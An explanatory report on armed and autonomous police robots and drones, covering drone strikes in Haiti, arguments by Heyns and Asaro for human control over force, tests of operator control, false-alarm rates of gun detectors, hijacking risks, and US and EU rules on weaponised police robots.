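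Recorded harm to residents has since fallen. BINUH counted 32 residents killed or injured by drones and a helicopter in the last quarter of 2025. For drones alone, it counted 69 in the first quarter of 2026, nine in the second and 14 in the third. Il Post reported in early December that the campaign was continuing but had slowed, partly because gangs had left the central districts that the task force attacked most often.

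No published count covers everyone the drones have killed up to December 2026. The subtraction gives 523 dead for January to March, but the first three weeks overlap with the period Human Rights Watch covered, so adding the two figures would count some people twice. Armed violence of all kinds killed 4,595 people in Haiti in the first ten months of the year, according to Arab News' *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force* (2026).

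More forces have acquired explosive drones. El Salvador sent more than 2,000 troops in late October to look for four missing airmen. The troops brought explosive drones, and three Salvadoran soldiers died when they mishandled one. The Gang Suppression Force told Il Post that it flies only reconnaissance drones. Gangs tried to test armed drones twice in May 2025 and failed both times.

### Armed robots on show in Beijing

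China's main counter-terrorism force, the People's Armed Police, also falls between policing and war. It guards government buildings, puts down riots and fights terrorism at home, but answers to the military leadership. From 13 to 15 October 2026 it hosted the Great Wall counter-terrorism forum in Beijing, with more than 320 delegates from 62 countries and international organisations. The exhibits included robot dogs carrying guns, humanoid robots and swarms of machines, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026).

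An exhibition shows the capabilities a force wants others to believe it has. Global Times reported that police or other units had already deployed "some" of the new systems in operations, but did not say which, so the report could refer to unarmed scouting drones or armed robot dogs. Video from the forum showed a robot dog walking ahead of armed police in a training exercise, apparently as a scout. China's army had already displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. None of this establishes that Chinese police have used an armed robot against anyone.

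Wu Husheng, of the force's engineering university, told Global Times that swarms of cheap, simple units could carry out precise strikes on "high-value targets". He said such systems could reduce harm to bystanders and that operations had to stay within the law. "High-value target" is a military term for a person whose loss would damage the enemy, and police rules have no such category. They allow an officer to kill a low-ranking gunman who is about to shoot a hostage, but not the leader who sent him if that leader is asleep at home.

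China's law gives police more room to use weapons than the UN's Basic Principles do. Article 62 of its 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law allows police to use weapons against people at the scene who hold guns or knives and are committing or preparing to commit violence, if a warning has failed. They may skip the warning in an emergency. "Preparing" could describe someone hours away from an attack, whom police might still be able to arrest. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life, but has never ratified it.

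### Surrendering to a robot

Companies have offered raid teams armed robots for years. In 2016, the Israeli firm General Robotics introduced Dogo, a 12-kilogram tracked robot that carries a pistol and enters a building ahead of the officers. There are few detailed public accounts of police using such a robot in a raid, and the better-known examples come from war.

In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade, flying drones and a ground robot loaded with explosives hit the Russian position first. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators did not attack, and drones guided the men to the Ukrainian lines. Like the rescues that Ukrainian units publicise, this one success is weak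 evidence of how often such operations work.

The law of war allowed the Ukrainians to attack without warning but required them to stop once the surrender was clear. Police storming a flat would normally have to offer a chance to surrender before the first explosion. They would also need an officer close enough to take the suspect into custody, or at least a loudspeaker and an agreed way out of the building.

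## What human control requires when a robot can use force

The drone strikes in Haiti show that a human operator does not guarantee lawful force. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns and the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro both examined the separate question of whether police could ever lawfully use force without a human decision, and concluded that a person must decide.

### Why Heyns and Asaro want a person to decide each time

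Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argued that there are stronger reasons to worry about autonomous weapons in policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, which soldiers do not have in the same way, and human rights rules require a more personal judgement about each use of force. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, wrote for the engineers who might build such machines. He called the question of how a robot should handle violence the "deadly design problem", and asked engineers to stop designing robots that use force against people. Their arguments fit together like this:

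1. Police may use force against a person only if he poses a threat and nothing less would stop it.
2. To know that, someone has to work out what he intends, what he is able to do, and how he would respond to other approaches.
3. Machines cannot reliably make these judgements.
4. Somebody must answer for the force, and people can fairly answer only for what they control.
5. A machine that decides to hurt or kill someone violates his dignity, even if it decides correctly.
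6. So a person must decide on every use of force.

The argument about judgement could weaken as machines improve, but the arguments about accountability and dignity would not. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asked whether machines can choose targets properly in war and whether they should. He would ban fully autonomous weapons even if they saved many lives.

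Asaro (2016), in the conference draft *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, explains why threats are hard to judge. A movement is a threat only if the person means harm and has some way of doing it, so a robot would have to understand both the physical situation and the person's state of mind. Almost any object can serve as a weapon, so the robot would have to tell when someone is using a cane as a club without treating everyone who walks with a cane as armed. A deaf man may ignore an order because he cannot hear it. Statistics don't settle such cases, because they give only the chance that similar people will attack. By moving in early, a robot might even provoke the resistance its software had predicted.

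This argument is strong when movements are ambiguous but much weaker in the worst emergencies. A man walking down a corridor shooting people leaves little doubt about his intentions. A machine could still confuse him with a plain-clothes officer shooting back, but so could a human pilot.

A robot cannot be imprisoned, which is the starting point of the accountability argument for human control. Heyns doubts that anyone else can be blamed for a decision that nobody controlled, and he warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. But the law often holds people responsible for things they do not control from moment to moment. In many American states, dog owners are liable for bites even if they were careful. A legislature could likewise make police departments liable for every injury their robots caused, even without fault. Criminal punishment is harder to arrange because it usually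 requires intent or at least recklessness. Accountability is therefore a good reason to make one person responsible for deploying an armed robot, but it does not by itself show that a person must approve every shot.

Remote control leaves little doubt about who is liable when a robot uses force. According to a legal comment that the Future of Life Institute published after the Dallas killing, liability is the same whether police send the bomb by robot or place it by hand.

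Only the dignity argument would still rule out a machine that made fewer mistakes than people. Asaro compares force with traffic cameras. A driver caught speeding by a camera can explain afterwards that he was taking a woman in labour to hospital, but someone who has been killed cannot appeal. Heyns would reject a machine that wrongly killed one person in a thousand even if officers wrongly killed two, though a suspect would probably rather face the machine. Experiments cannot settle that disagreement because it is about values. The dignity argument also requires the human decision to be more than a formality, because an officer who confirms whatever the software proposes gives the suspect no more of a hearing than the software would.

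The same reasoning applies to force that is not meant to kill, though less strongly because mistakes are less final. Injuries from pepper gel, for example, usually heal, and the victim can sue. But if a machine sprayed people without human approval, it would still be unclear who had judged the force necessary. Amnesty International's *AI Submission to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) objects to autonomous weapons for both lethal and less-lethal force, because they depersonalise policing and weaken the public consent that policing depends on.

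### The case for letting the machine act

An officer who fears for his life may shoot too soon. In July 2016 a Minnesota officer, Jeronimo Yanez, shot and killed Philando Castile, a motorist who had a permit to carry a gun and had just told Yanez he was carrying one. Castile's death was one of those the Dallas marchers were protesting. An opinion piece in Reason (2020) concedes that a robot would not have shot Castile as Yanez did unless someone had programmed it to.

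Experimental evidence supports the point about fear. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012), 36 police officers responded to filmed suspects who either fired or surrendered. In one condition, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets back at the officers, and the threat of being hit made them more likely to shoot suspects who were surrendering.

Heyns sets out the argument fairly as it applies to war. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to survive, while a robot could move closer and return fire only if the stranger fired first. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended some autonomous weapons on similar grounds. The lawyer Yana Welinder expects robots to make some threats less immediate, so that police need deadly force less often.

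Most of this benefit comes from the officer's absence, so a remote-controlled robot also provides it, because a pilot behind a wall has little reason to panic. Asaro draws a stricter conclusion from the officer's absence, that a robot could use force only to protect somebody else. Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* quotes him as saying that "a robot has no right to self-defense".

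Speed is the only advantage unique to autonomous machines. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair and colleagues, 2011), SWAT officers aimed at role-players who were holding guns but not pointing them at anyone. When a role-player decided to shoot, he took 0.38 seconds on average, and the officers took 0.39 seconds to fire back. A remote operator with an added quarter-second delay in video and commands would fire about 0.26 seconds after the suspect. An autonomous machine in the same room could in principle fire before him.

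But a robot can't both wait and act quickly in the same situation. If a gunman threatens only the robot, it can wait for him to fire, and even if he does, it has no grounds for killing him. If he is threatening a hostage, the hostage may die if the robot waits for the first shot. The robot would have to fire as he began to raise the gun, which requires the most difficult kind of judgement about intention. Suppose he raises the gun a hundred times during a long siege without meaning to shoot. If the software had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading each movement, it would have a 63 per cent chance of firing needlessly at least once.

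Perfection is the wrong standard for police robots, since officers are far from perfect themselves. The writer in Reason applies it when objecting that the case for robots assumes perfect ethics and execution. Heyns instead compares machines with people in the same situation, then holds the machines to a somewhat higher standard because greater control brings greater responsibility. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for police, which would need to measure how often robots and officers each kill someone who was no threat and how often each fail to save a victim.

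*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, starts from the middle position that machines may be able to follow the rules of war, but people should keep making decisions that involve complex and conflicting values. In a siege, this might allow a commander to approve in advance a shot to be fired only if a particular man puts his gun to a hostage's head. Commanders give snipers such conditional orders, but a sniper can hold his fire if he notices that the "gun" is a phone or that the hostage has moved. Software would check only for exceptions its programmers had thought of.

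Letting a robot act at machine speed would be easier to justify when it protects people without hurting anyone. Asaro suggests that a robot could grab a blunt weapon or put itself between the attacker and his victim. An unarmed robot could do this without waiting for permission. If the software was wrong, the worst result might be a broken robot, though startling a man with a gun could be dangerous.

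### How to test whether a person is in control

Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, also wrote a UN report on managing demonstrations. It recommends that officers using advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force" (quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*). Roff and Moyes (2016) add in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts him, without understanding what is happening, is not really in control.

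These principles are right, but a police department cannot measure them directly. It can, however, test the conditions that make control possible.

| Condition | A test that a department could run |
|---|---|
| Enough sight of the scene | Using only the robot's video, operators correctly report what role-players are holding and who else is in the room |
| Enough time | When a role-player drops his weapon, the operator can stop the force before it reaches him |
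| Understanding of the system | Before each mission, the operator can predict what the robot will do if the link fails or it loses sight of the suspect |
| Authority to refuse | Operators turn down bad orders and false alerts in exercises, and suffer no penalty for refusing in real operations |
| A working stop | An instructor triggers the stop without warning, and the robot halts within a set time and distance |
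| A record | An outsider can reconstruct who saw what, who gave the order and when |
| A named responsible person | The log contains one officer's name before the robot moves |

A department should not arm a robot that fails any of these tests, because passing one does not make up for failing another. For example, an operator who clearly sees a man surrendering still cannot stop the robot if the stop button fails.

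The authority to refuse is the hardest condition to test. If an operator has approved the software's last 200 suggestions, the software may be excellent or the operator may have stopped checking. To test for this problem among American airport screeners, software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, and supervisors see who notices them. Police could insert false alerts into exercises in the same way, though never into a live operation.

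Operators can also lose their understanding of a robot when its software changes. Heyns distinguishes automatic systems, which respond predictably, from autonomous ones, which may not, partly because some learn from experience. An operator who trained in March may not know how a robot behaves after its maker replaces the tracking software in June. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, suggests limiting how often robots receive updates, mainly because attackers can exploit them. Preserving operators' understanding is a second reason for police to limit updates, and they should retest operators after every significant one.

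The responsible person should be the officer who orders the force, because he has information from negotiators and from officers outside that the operator may lack. But the operator is the last to see the suspect before force is used. If he sees the man surrender, he must be free to ignore the order, and the record should show that he did so and why. It should also be clear which single person can trigger the weapon, unlike in Dallas, where two officers held detonators.

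### What delay, narrow views and trust do to operators

Even a short delay makes people much worse at hitting a target. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993), eight people moved a cursor onto targets on a screen. When the cursor lagged by 225 milliseconds, they took 64 per cent longer and made about three times as many errors as they did with almost no lag. With longer delays, people stop steering continuously. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (Ferrell, 1965), operators of a mechanical hand made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again. That works well for turning a door handle but not for following a man who is running.

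At 60 miles an hour, the top ramming speed of the American school drones, a drone covers 26.8 metres a second. If the total delay between camera, pilot's screen and drone is 0.25 seconds, the drone flies 6.7 metres in that time. If the pilot then takes 0.39 seconds to react, the time SWAT officers needed with their guns already aimed, it flies another 10.5 metres. Even braking at twice the force of gravity, it would need about 18 more metres to stop, for a total of roughly 35 metres. A pilot who saw the suspect drop his gun when the drone was 20 metres away could not stop it in time, though the pilot might be able to steer it past the suspect.

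At 15 miles an hour, the same calculation gives between 5 and 6 metres. A speed limit near people is therefore one of the simplest ways to preserve human control. It would make the drone easier to shoot down and slower to reach a gunman, which is a serious drawback when he is killing people. The police could set a high limit for the approach and a low one for the last few metres.

A narrow camera view can also make it hard for operators to understand the scene. In *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Burke, Murphy and colleagues followed robot operators through a 16-hour search-and-rescue exercise. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They also had trouble fitting the camera's view into their understanding of the whole site, and relied on nearby teammates to help. In a siege, only the suspect and his hostages are in the room with the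 robot, so no teammate there can help the operator. A second camera, perhaps on a small drone, could partly fill that role. Police could require views from two angles before using force, unless waiting for the second view would plainly lead to a death.

Operators may also trust software too much. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed wrong advice from the aid that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always accurate.

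People have also died in war because crews had the formal power to intervene but too little information to use it well. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after software had misidentified both aircraft as missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. The army had a reason to do this, since a crew under heavy missile attack has no time to check each target.

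The most relevant experiment for police tested information from a dispatcher rather than from software. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 officers in a shooting simulator and sent them to a suspected trespasser. In one version, the man pulled out a phone. Among officers wrongly told that he seemed to have a gun, 62 per cent shot him, compared with 28 per cent of those told nothing about an object and 6 per cent of those told about the phone. A false gun alert from software would probably have a similar effect, because it also reaches officers before they see the person.

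None of these experiments tested police pilots with armed robots, so they cannot show how often such pilots would make mistakes. A pilot behind cover would have more time than Taylor's officers had, which might reduce the effect of a false alert. A department could test this cheaply by repeating Taylor's experiment with its own pilots and video from the robot.

### Why most gun alarms can be false

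Consider a detector that catches 99 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unarmed people, in a place where one person in 10,000 is armed. If a million people walk past, 100 of them have guns and 999,900 do not. The detector flags 99 of the armed people and 9,999 of the unarmed ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent:

Share of alarms that are right = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

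Most of the detector's alerts are wrong because unarmed people far outnumber armed ones. For half its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag only about one unarmed person in 10,000. A human reviewer as accurate as the software could also raise the share of correct alerts to about 50 per cent, provided that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the software's. They usually won't be if the reviewer is looking at the same blurred picture.

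The detector does much better in a siege, where police already know that someone has a gun, but not well enough for a robot to act on it alone. With one gunman and 30 hostages in a room, and everyone in view, the detector would flag the gunman 99 per cent of the time and would also flag an average of 0.3 hostages, so nearly a quarter of its alarms would point at a hostage. Even a correct alarm would not justify force, because a man may be holding a gun without being about to use it.

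Baltimore County's false alarm in October 2025 shows that human reviewers can correctly reject an alert and still fail to protect someone. After the software mistook the pupil's crisp packet for a gun, school security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this, according to her letter to families. She reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more officers, and they arrived with guns drawn. Omnilert, the company that makes the software, said that the process had worked as intended, but it worked only up to the cancellation, which didn't reach the armed officers. If the alert had gone straight to an armed drone, the reviewers would have had seconds to stop the drone.

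Software can also identify an object correctly but misinterpret the scene. In an imaginary case from Colledanchise, a bystander reports trespassers in an abandoned building, and police send a drone in first. The trespassers are playing airsoft, a game played with replica guns that shoot plastic pellets. The drone detects a woman firing a rifle at a man and shocks her with a Taser. A better camera might not have prevented this, since many replicas look real. The software would have had to recognize that the two were playing.

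Colledanchise acknowledges that people also misjudge such scenes. In Sweden, three officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. In another of his examples, an officer fired at an autistic man whom he believed to be holding a therapist hostage. Colledanchise places this in California, but it appears to be the 2016 shooting in North Miami, Florida. There, the supposed weapon was a toy truck, and the officer hit the therapist, who was lying on his back with his hands up and had been shouting that it was a toy.

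A human decision doesn't protect anyone if the person makes it in a hurry or without listening. A drone pilot could at least ask the airsoft players over the speaker to put down their rifles, and wait for an answer without risking his own life. But if someone really was shooting at people, another person could die during that pause. The pilot would have to look for other evidence, such as blood or people running away.

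### When the link fails or someone else takes control

A robot that loses its control link should never start using force, and should end any force it has already begun, as far as it can. An electric shock should stop, a gas valve should close, and a drone about to ram someone should brake or turn away. A ground robot pressing against a person should back off. A robot cannot recall gas already in the room, so operators should release gas only when they would accept losing contact a second later.

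In the safest design, the robot's permission to use force expires unless the operator keeps renewing it. The robot receives a signal ten times a second while the operator holds down a switch, and it disarms itself if three signals in a row fail to arrive. That takes 0.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers 8 metres, so this safeguard also works better at lower speeds.

Many consumer drones fly back to their starting point when they lose signal. In a house, this could send a drone into a ceiling or a hostage. Landing immediately is safer for bystanders but may leave the drone and its pepper gel within the suspect's reach. The Stockholm SWAT officers raised the same risk about gas. A lock that only the police can open would keep the suspect from using the gel.

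Supporters of autonomy can object that if armed robots need a link to an operator, a suspect with a cheap jammer could disable every one that police sent in. Armies use weapons that finish an attack without a link for much the same reason. But a police robot can often trail a cable, and Russian and Ukrainian forces already fly large numbers of drones on thin optical fibres that radio jamming cannot affect. If the cable breaks, police can usually hold their cordon and wait. If the suspect is killing hostages, officers have to go in, as they would have without the robot.

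Hijacking is more dangerous than a lost link because the robot keeps obeying commands, but from the wrong person. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the commands. The robot also needs authentication, a check that each command came from its operator, because an attacker could otherwise record an encrypted command and send it again. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Colledanchise had imagined a similar attack four years earlier, in which household robots passed malicious software to every robot of the same brand they met.

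An attacker may be able to misdirect a robot without hacking it. In another of Colledanchise's examples, criminals keep moving cardboard boxes into the path of a delivery robot until its navigation software takes it into an alley, where they steal it. A barricaded suspect could use doors and furniture to lure a self-driving robot in the same way. He might also fool its cameras with a picture. Colledanchise printed a picture of a fire extinguisher, and a commercial image-recognition service labelled it as a real one with 94 per cent confidence. A hostage-taker could try taping a picture of a gun to a hostage, which is another reason not to let software choose targets.

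Some of Colledanchise's defences would suit police robots. One is a separate program that sets a time limit for reaching each destination and warns the operator if the robot is late. This would detect the moving boxes, though not a picture of a gun. Another places safety functions above ordinary tasks in the robot's software, where users cannot change them. On a police robot, the stop command should have the highest priority, and no officer should be able to switch it off during a mission.

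A hijacker may control the main link, so police also need a way to disarm the weapon without it, such as a second radio or a timer that cuts power to the payload. Someone should inspect the robot by hand whenever it has been out of police control, because a criminal can tamper with it without changing its software. In one of Colledanchise's examples, a criminal glues a bomb over a warehouse robot's battery light, and the bomb explodes when the light turns red.

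### What each view would let software do

The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium that covers much more than autonomous weapons. Even with an officer at the controls, police could not put a weapon on a robot for use against people, use any payload in a way likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with the machine. One reason for such a broad rule is Asaro's worry that a single successful rescue by robot could justify much wider use. American police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots, but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year.

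Heyns also had doubts about remote control. In 2014, according to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, he said that an armed drone with a human pilot "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as use minimum force and help people in need. But his 2016 article accepts machine autonomy that leaves people in meaningful control, as long as those people meet a higher standard of responsibility.

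A broad moratorium is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on the quality of someone's decision. But it would also prevent police from delivering pepper gel remotely when they would otherwise shoot someone. If police used the gel as they have used Tasers, though, they would seldom use it in place of a gun.

The table compares four views. None includes a list of permitted functions, so many of the entries are inferences from the views' general principles. The Leiden thesis chapter and Arkin's argument were mainly about war, so their entries show what the same reasoning would allow police to do.

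| Function | Heyns: a person must control all force | Asaro and the Policing Project: no force by robot for now | Leiden thesis: people decide where values conflict | Arkin: machines may act if they do better than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, climb stairs and map a building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look for people and flag possible guns | Yes, if an officer checks | Yes, on an unarmed robot | Yes | Yes |
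| Move between an attacker and his victim | Yes | Yes, if unlikely to hurt anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a weapon aimed at a suspect whom an officer chose | Yes, if the officer can stop it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out force that an officer orders at that moment | Yes, under stricter responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use less-lethal force without approval | No | No | Perhaps, in simple cases | Yes, if tests show fewer errors |
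| Use lethal force without approval | No | No | Rarely, if ever | Yes, if tests show fewer errors |
| Stop using force when the link fails or the suspect surrenders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

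## Laws and department rules on armed police robots

Rules on police robots mostly cover what a robot may carry and whom it may hurt. Hardly any cover what the operator can see or how quickly they can stop the robot. Some forbid police from putting any weapon on a robot, while others forbid only using a robot to kill. The broadest forbid using a robot to harm people in any way, including hitting them or pinning them down with an unarmed robot. Very few rules specifically address robots using force without a human decision.

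The United States has no general federal law on armed police robots that operate on the ground. In 2018, Congress banned flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a fine of up to $25,000. The ban covers weapons that can readily cause death or serious injury, so it probably doesn't cover pepper gel. Whether it applies inside buildings is also doubtful, because the FAA does not control flights there. States, cities and police departments have therefore written most of the important rules.

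### San Francisco's reversal and Oakland's shotgun

Two California cities considered rules for armed police robots in 2022 because of a state law, Assembly Bill 481. It requires police to get their local governing body to approve a policy for military-style equipment, including equipment they already own.

*Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (Sam Biddle, The Intercept, 2022) reports that Oakland police told a committee of the city's civilian police commission that they wanted the option of loading live shotgun shells into a bomb robot's disruptor. The department quickly dropped the idea. A later chief could ask again but would need the city council's approval.

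Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its city council, added a sentence to a draft policy to forbid police from using robots for force against anyone. Police struck it out and proposed a rule allowing officers to use robots for deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. The board approved an amended version by 8 votes to 3 on November 29, 2022.

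The San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that none of its robots carried lethal weapons and that it had no plans to add guns. In extreme circumstances, a robot would carry an explosive charge to break into a building where a violent or armed person was hiding, and the charge would "incapacitate or disorient" that person. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise this.

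Limiting the decision to three senior officials would have kept a junior officer from ordering an explosion in a panic. But a chief at headquarters knows even less than the operator about what the suspect is doing in the last few seconds, and the statement lists no further check before detonation. The department's classification of the charge was a bigger problem. The charge counted as intermediate force and moved to the top category only if it killed or seriously injured someone, so officers would have learned how serious their use of force was only after the explosion.

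A week later, after a fierce public backlash, the supervisors banned police from killing with robots and sent the question back to a committee. The ban still appears to be in force. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group based in the city, described it as the first of its kind in any city. EFF warned other cities that copying the ban would not be enough, and said their rules should also cover drones and less-lethal force.

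The policy gap is more pressing for drones. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, report that the city's police began flying drones regularly two years earlier and that the written policy has not kept up with their use. The department has proposed a new policy.

### New York's ban and the bill to make it permanent

New York's police forbid more than San Francisco does, but the department set these rules itself. The NYPD policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (February 4, 2026) names three machines: Boston Dynamics' Spot, which the department calls Digidog, and two small tracked robots, the PackBot and the Avatar. The robots carry no weapons, and officers may not use them to control crowds, to harm anyone on purpose, or to immobilise a suspect, for example by pinning him to the floor. A supervisor from the tactical unit or the technical support unit decides whether to send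 a robot in, and the policy gives nobody the power to approve force.

The policy does less to help investigate mistakes. The department logs the time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer of each deployment, but does not record the robots' video or sound. If a robot injured someone, investigators would have no recording of what the operator saw and heard. Officers also do not ask a court for permission, reasoning that they use the robots only in emergencies. The policy bars the robots from transporting people, which seems to rule out dragging a wounded hostage to safety.

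A police department can rewrite its own policy. City law requires the NYPD to publish policies like this one, but not to get the City Council's approval for them. In the spring of 2026 or shortly before, CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reported that council member Jennifer Gutierrez was about to introduce a bill to make the ban permanent. The bill would stop the department from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or from using any robot in a way likely to injure someone. It would not apply to drones, which companies are now arming. It is unclear whether the council has since acted on the bill.

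Two council members had proposed a very similar ban earlier, in March 2021. Their bill was just fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other governments. It never became law, and five years later the ban was still a department policy.

### The Massachusetts Responsible Robotics Act

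The most detailed American proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), which its supporters call the Responsible Robotics Act. It would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. "Weapon" covers guns, explosives, weaponised lasers, chemical irritants and any other device designed to injure or incapacitate a person, so a Taser or a drone's pepper gel would count. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years' imprisonment, and a fourth up to 15 years.

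The ban is aimed at civilians as much as at police. When Michael Day introduced the bill on the House floor, he cited the case of a Tennessee man caught preparing to bomb an electricity substation with a drone, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. The ban would also prohibit a private company from keeping pepper-gel drones in a Massachusetts school.

A separate clause makes it a crime to use any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. The exceptions for police do not cover this clause, so an officer who pinned a suspect down with a robot would be committing a crime. Using Spot to corner the man in Hyannis in 2024 might have come close to breaking this rule, if a court had treated blocking his way as an attempt to restrain him.

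Police may use an armed robot for only three purposes:

- to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives
- to destroy property when someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured
- to develop, test or train for the permitted uses

As written, the exception for imminent threats only allows police to use a robot to destroy property, such as by blowing open a door to reach hostages. They could not use one to carry tear gas into a room to drive a man out. A repeat of the Dallas killing would also be a crime, although the officers could still argue in court that they had acted to save lives. Press and legal summaries make the exception sound much wider. The Gazette reported that police could still use weaponised robots for "imminent threats", and the law firm Mintz described the exception similarly in an analysis republished by Mondaq.

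The same wording might protect officers who blow up an occupied building. In Dixmont, Maine, state police used a robot to blow up a house while the suspect was inside. If officers in Massachusetts did the same, they could say that they meant to destroy only the building and that lives were in imminent danger. Legislators could fix this by limiting the exception to explosions that are unlikely to injure anyone.

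Other clauses also need correcting. The ban on arming robots would not cover an officer flying an unarmed drone into someone's head, though ordinary assault law would still apply. The training exception refers to the wrong clause, so read literally it allows training in destroying property but not in bomb disposal. Day told the House that where police need a warrant to enter a place, they would also need one to send in a robot. But the text requires this only for robots that carry a weapon or a disruptor, so ordinary constitutional law would govern robots that carry only cameras.

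Police would have to file quarterly reports on every use of an armed robot, including its target, the reason and whether they had a warrant. The state would publish the reports once a year. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue. The Defense Department is the only exempt federal agency, so the ban as written would cover ICE, but federal officers are usually immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorises.

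The bill does not seem to have become law. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, and it went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows no later action, and the bill was still in that committee at the end of August, so it did not pass on its own before the formal session ended on July 31. Mintz had suggested that legislators might add its text to a larger economic development bill, which LegiScan's record of H.5444 would not necessarily show.

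The Massachusetts legislature can still pass bills in informal sessions until its term ends in January 2027, but a single objection can stop a bill there. Representative John Gaskey, who cast the only vote against this bill, could therefore block its final House vote. Like most bills, the previous version expired when the last legislature's term ended, according to BillTrack50's *MA H4832* (2024). Legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017.

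### Other states

North Dakota passed one of the first laws on armed police drones in 2015. Its sponsor, Rick Becker, wanted to ban all weapons on them. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports that a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute, so that the law bars only lethal weapons. Police there can therefore legally arm drones with pepper spray or Tasers. The effect of such a ban depends largely on who decides what counts as lethal. San Francisco's police, for example, were prepared to classify an explosive charge as intermediate force.

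Some other states have stricter rules. In 2023, Illinois banned police from fitting drones with any weapon, lethal or not, in the same law that let them fly drones over large public events. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, except in test operations at one coastal site. Wisconsin makes operating a weaponised drone a felony and exempts soldiers but not police. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writes that Americans are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is nearly true for ground robots but overstated for drones.

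In 2024, both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a ban on making, selling or operating armed robots. Police Magazine reports that the ban deliberately had no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that officers sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects, to drive them into the open or to protect officers. A new bill cleared a state Senate committee in spring 2025 after a tense argument over an exception for police, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025).

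The Massachusetts and California bills show how contentious police exceptions are, whereas few legislators object to jailing a civilian who mounts a rifle on a robot dog. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported that a proposed ban in New York State was aimed at civilians, while a bill in Montana would have barred everyone, including local police, from weaponising robots.

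### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains no rule on robots that use force. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, but covers ordinary police work. Its bans include using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime and, with exceptions, real-time face recognition by police in public places. The Act also lists high-risk police uses, which will require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. That list includes tools for profiling suspects and weighing evidence, but not weapons or software that detects guns.

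Of the Act's provisions, its rules on face recognition come closest to limiting autonomous force. Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because a real-time system has matched their face. This rule would prohibit a robot from shooting whoever its camera matched to a wanted person, but not from shooting anyone holding a gun, because detecting a gun does not identify the person.

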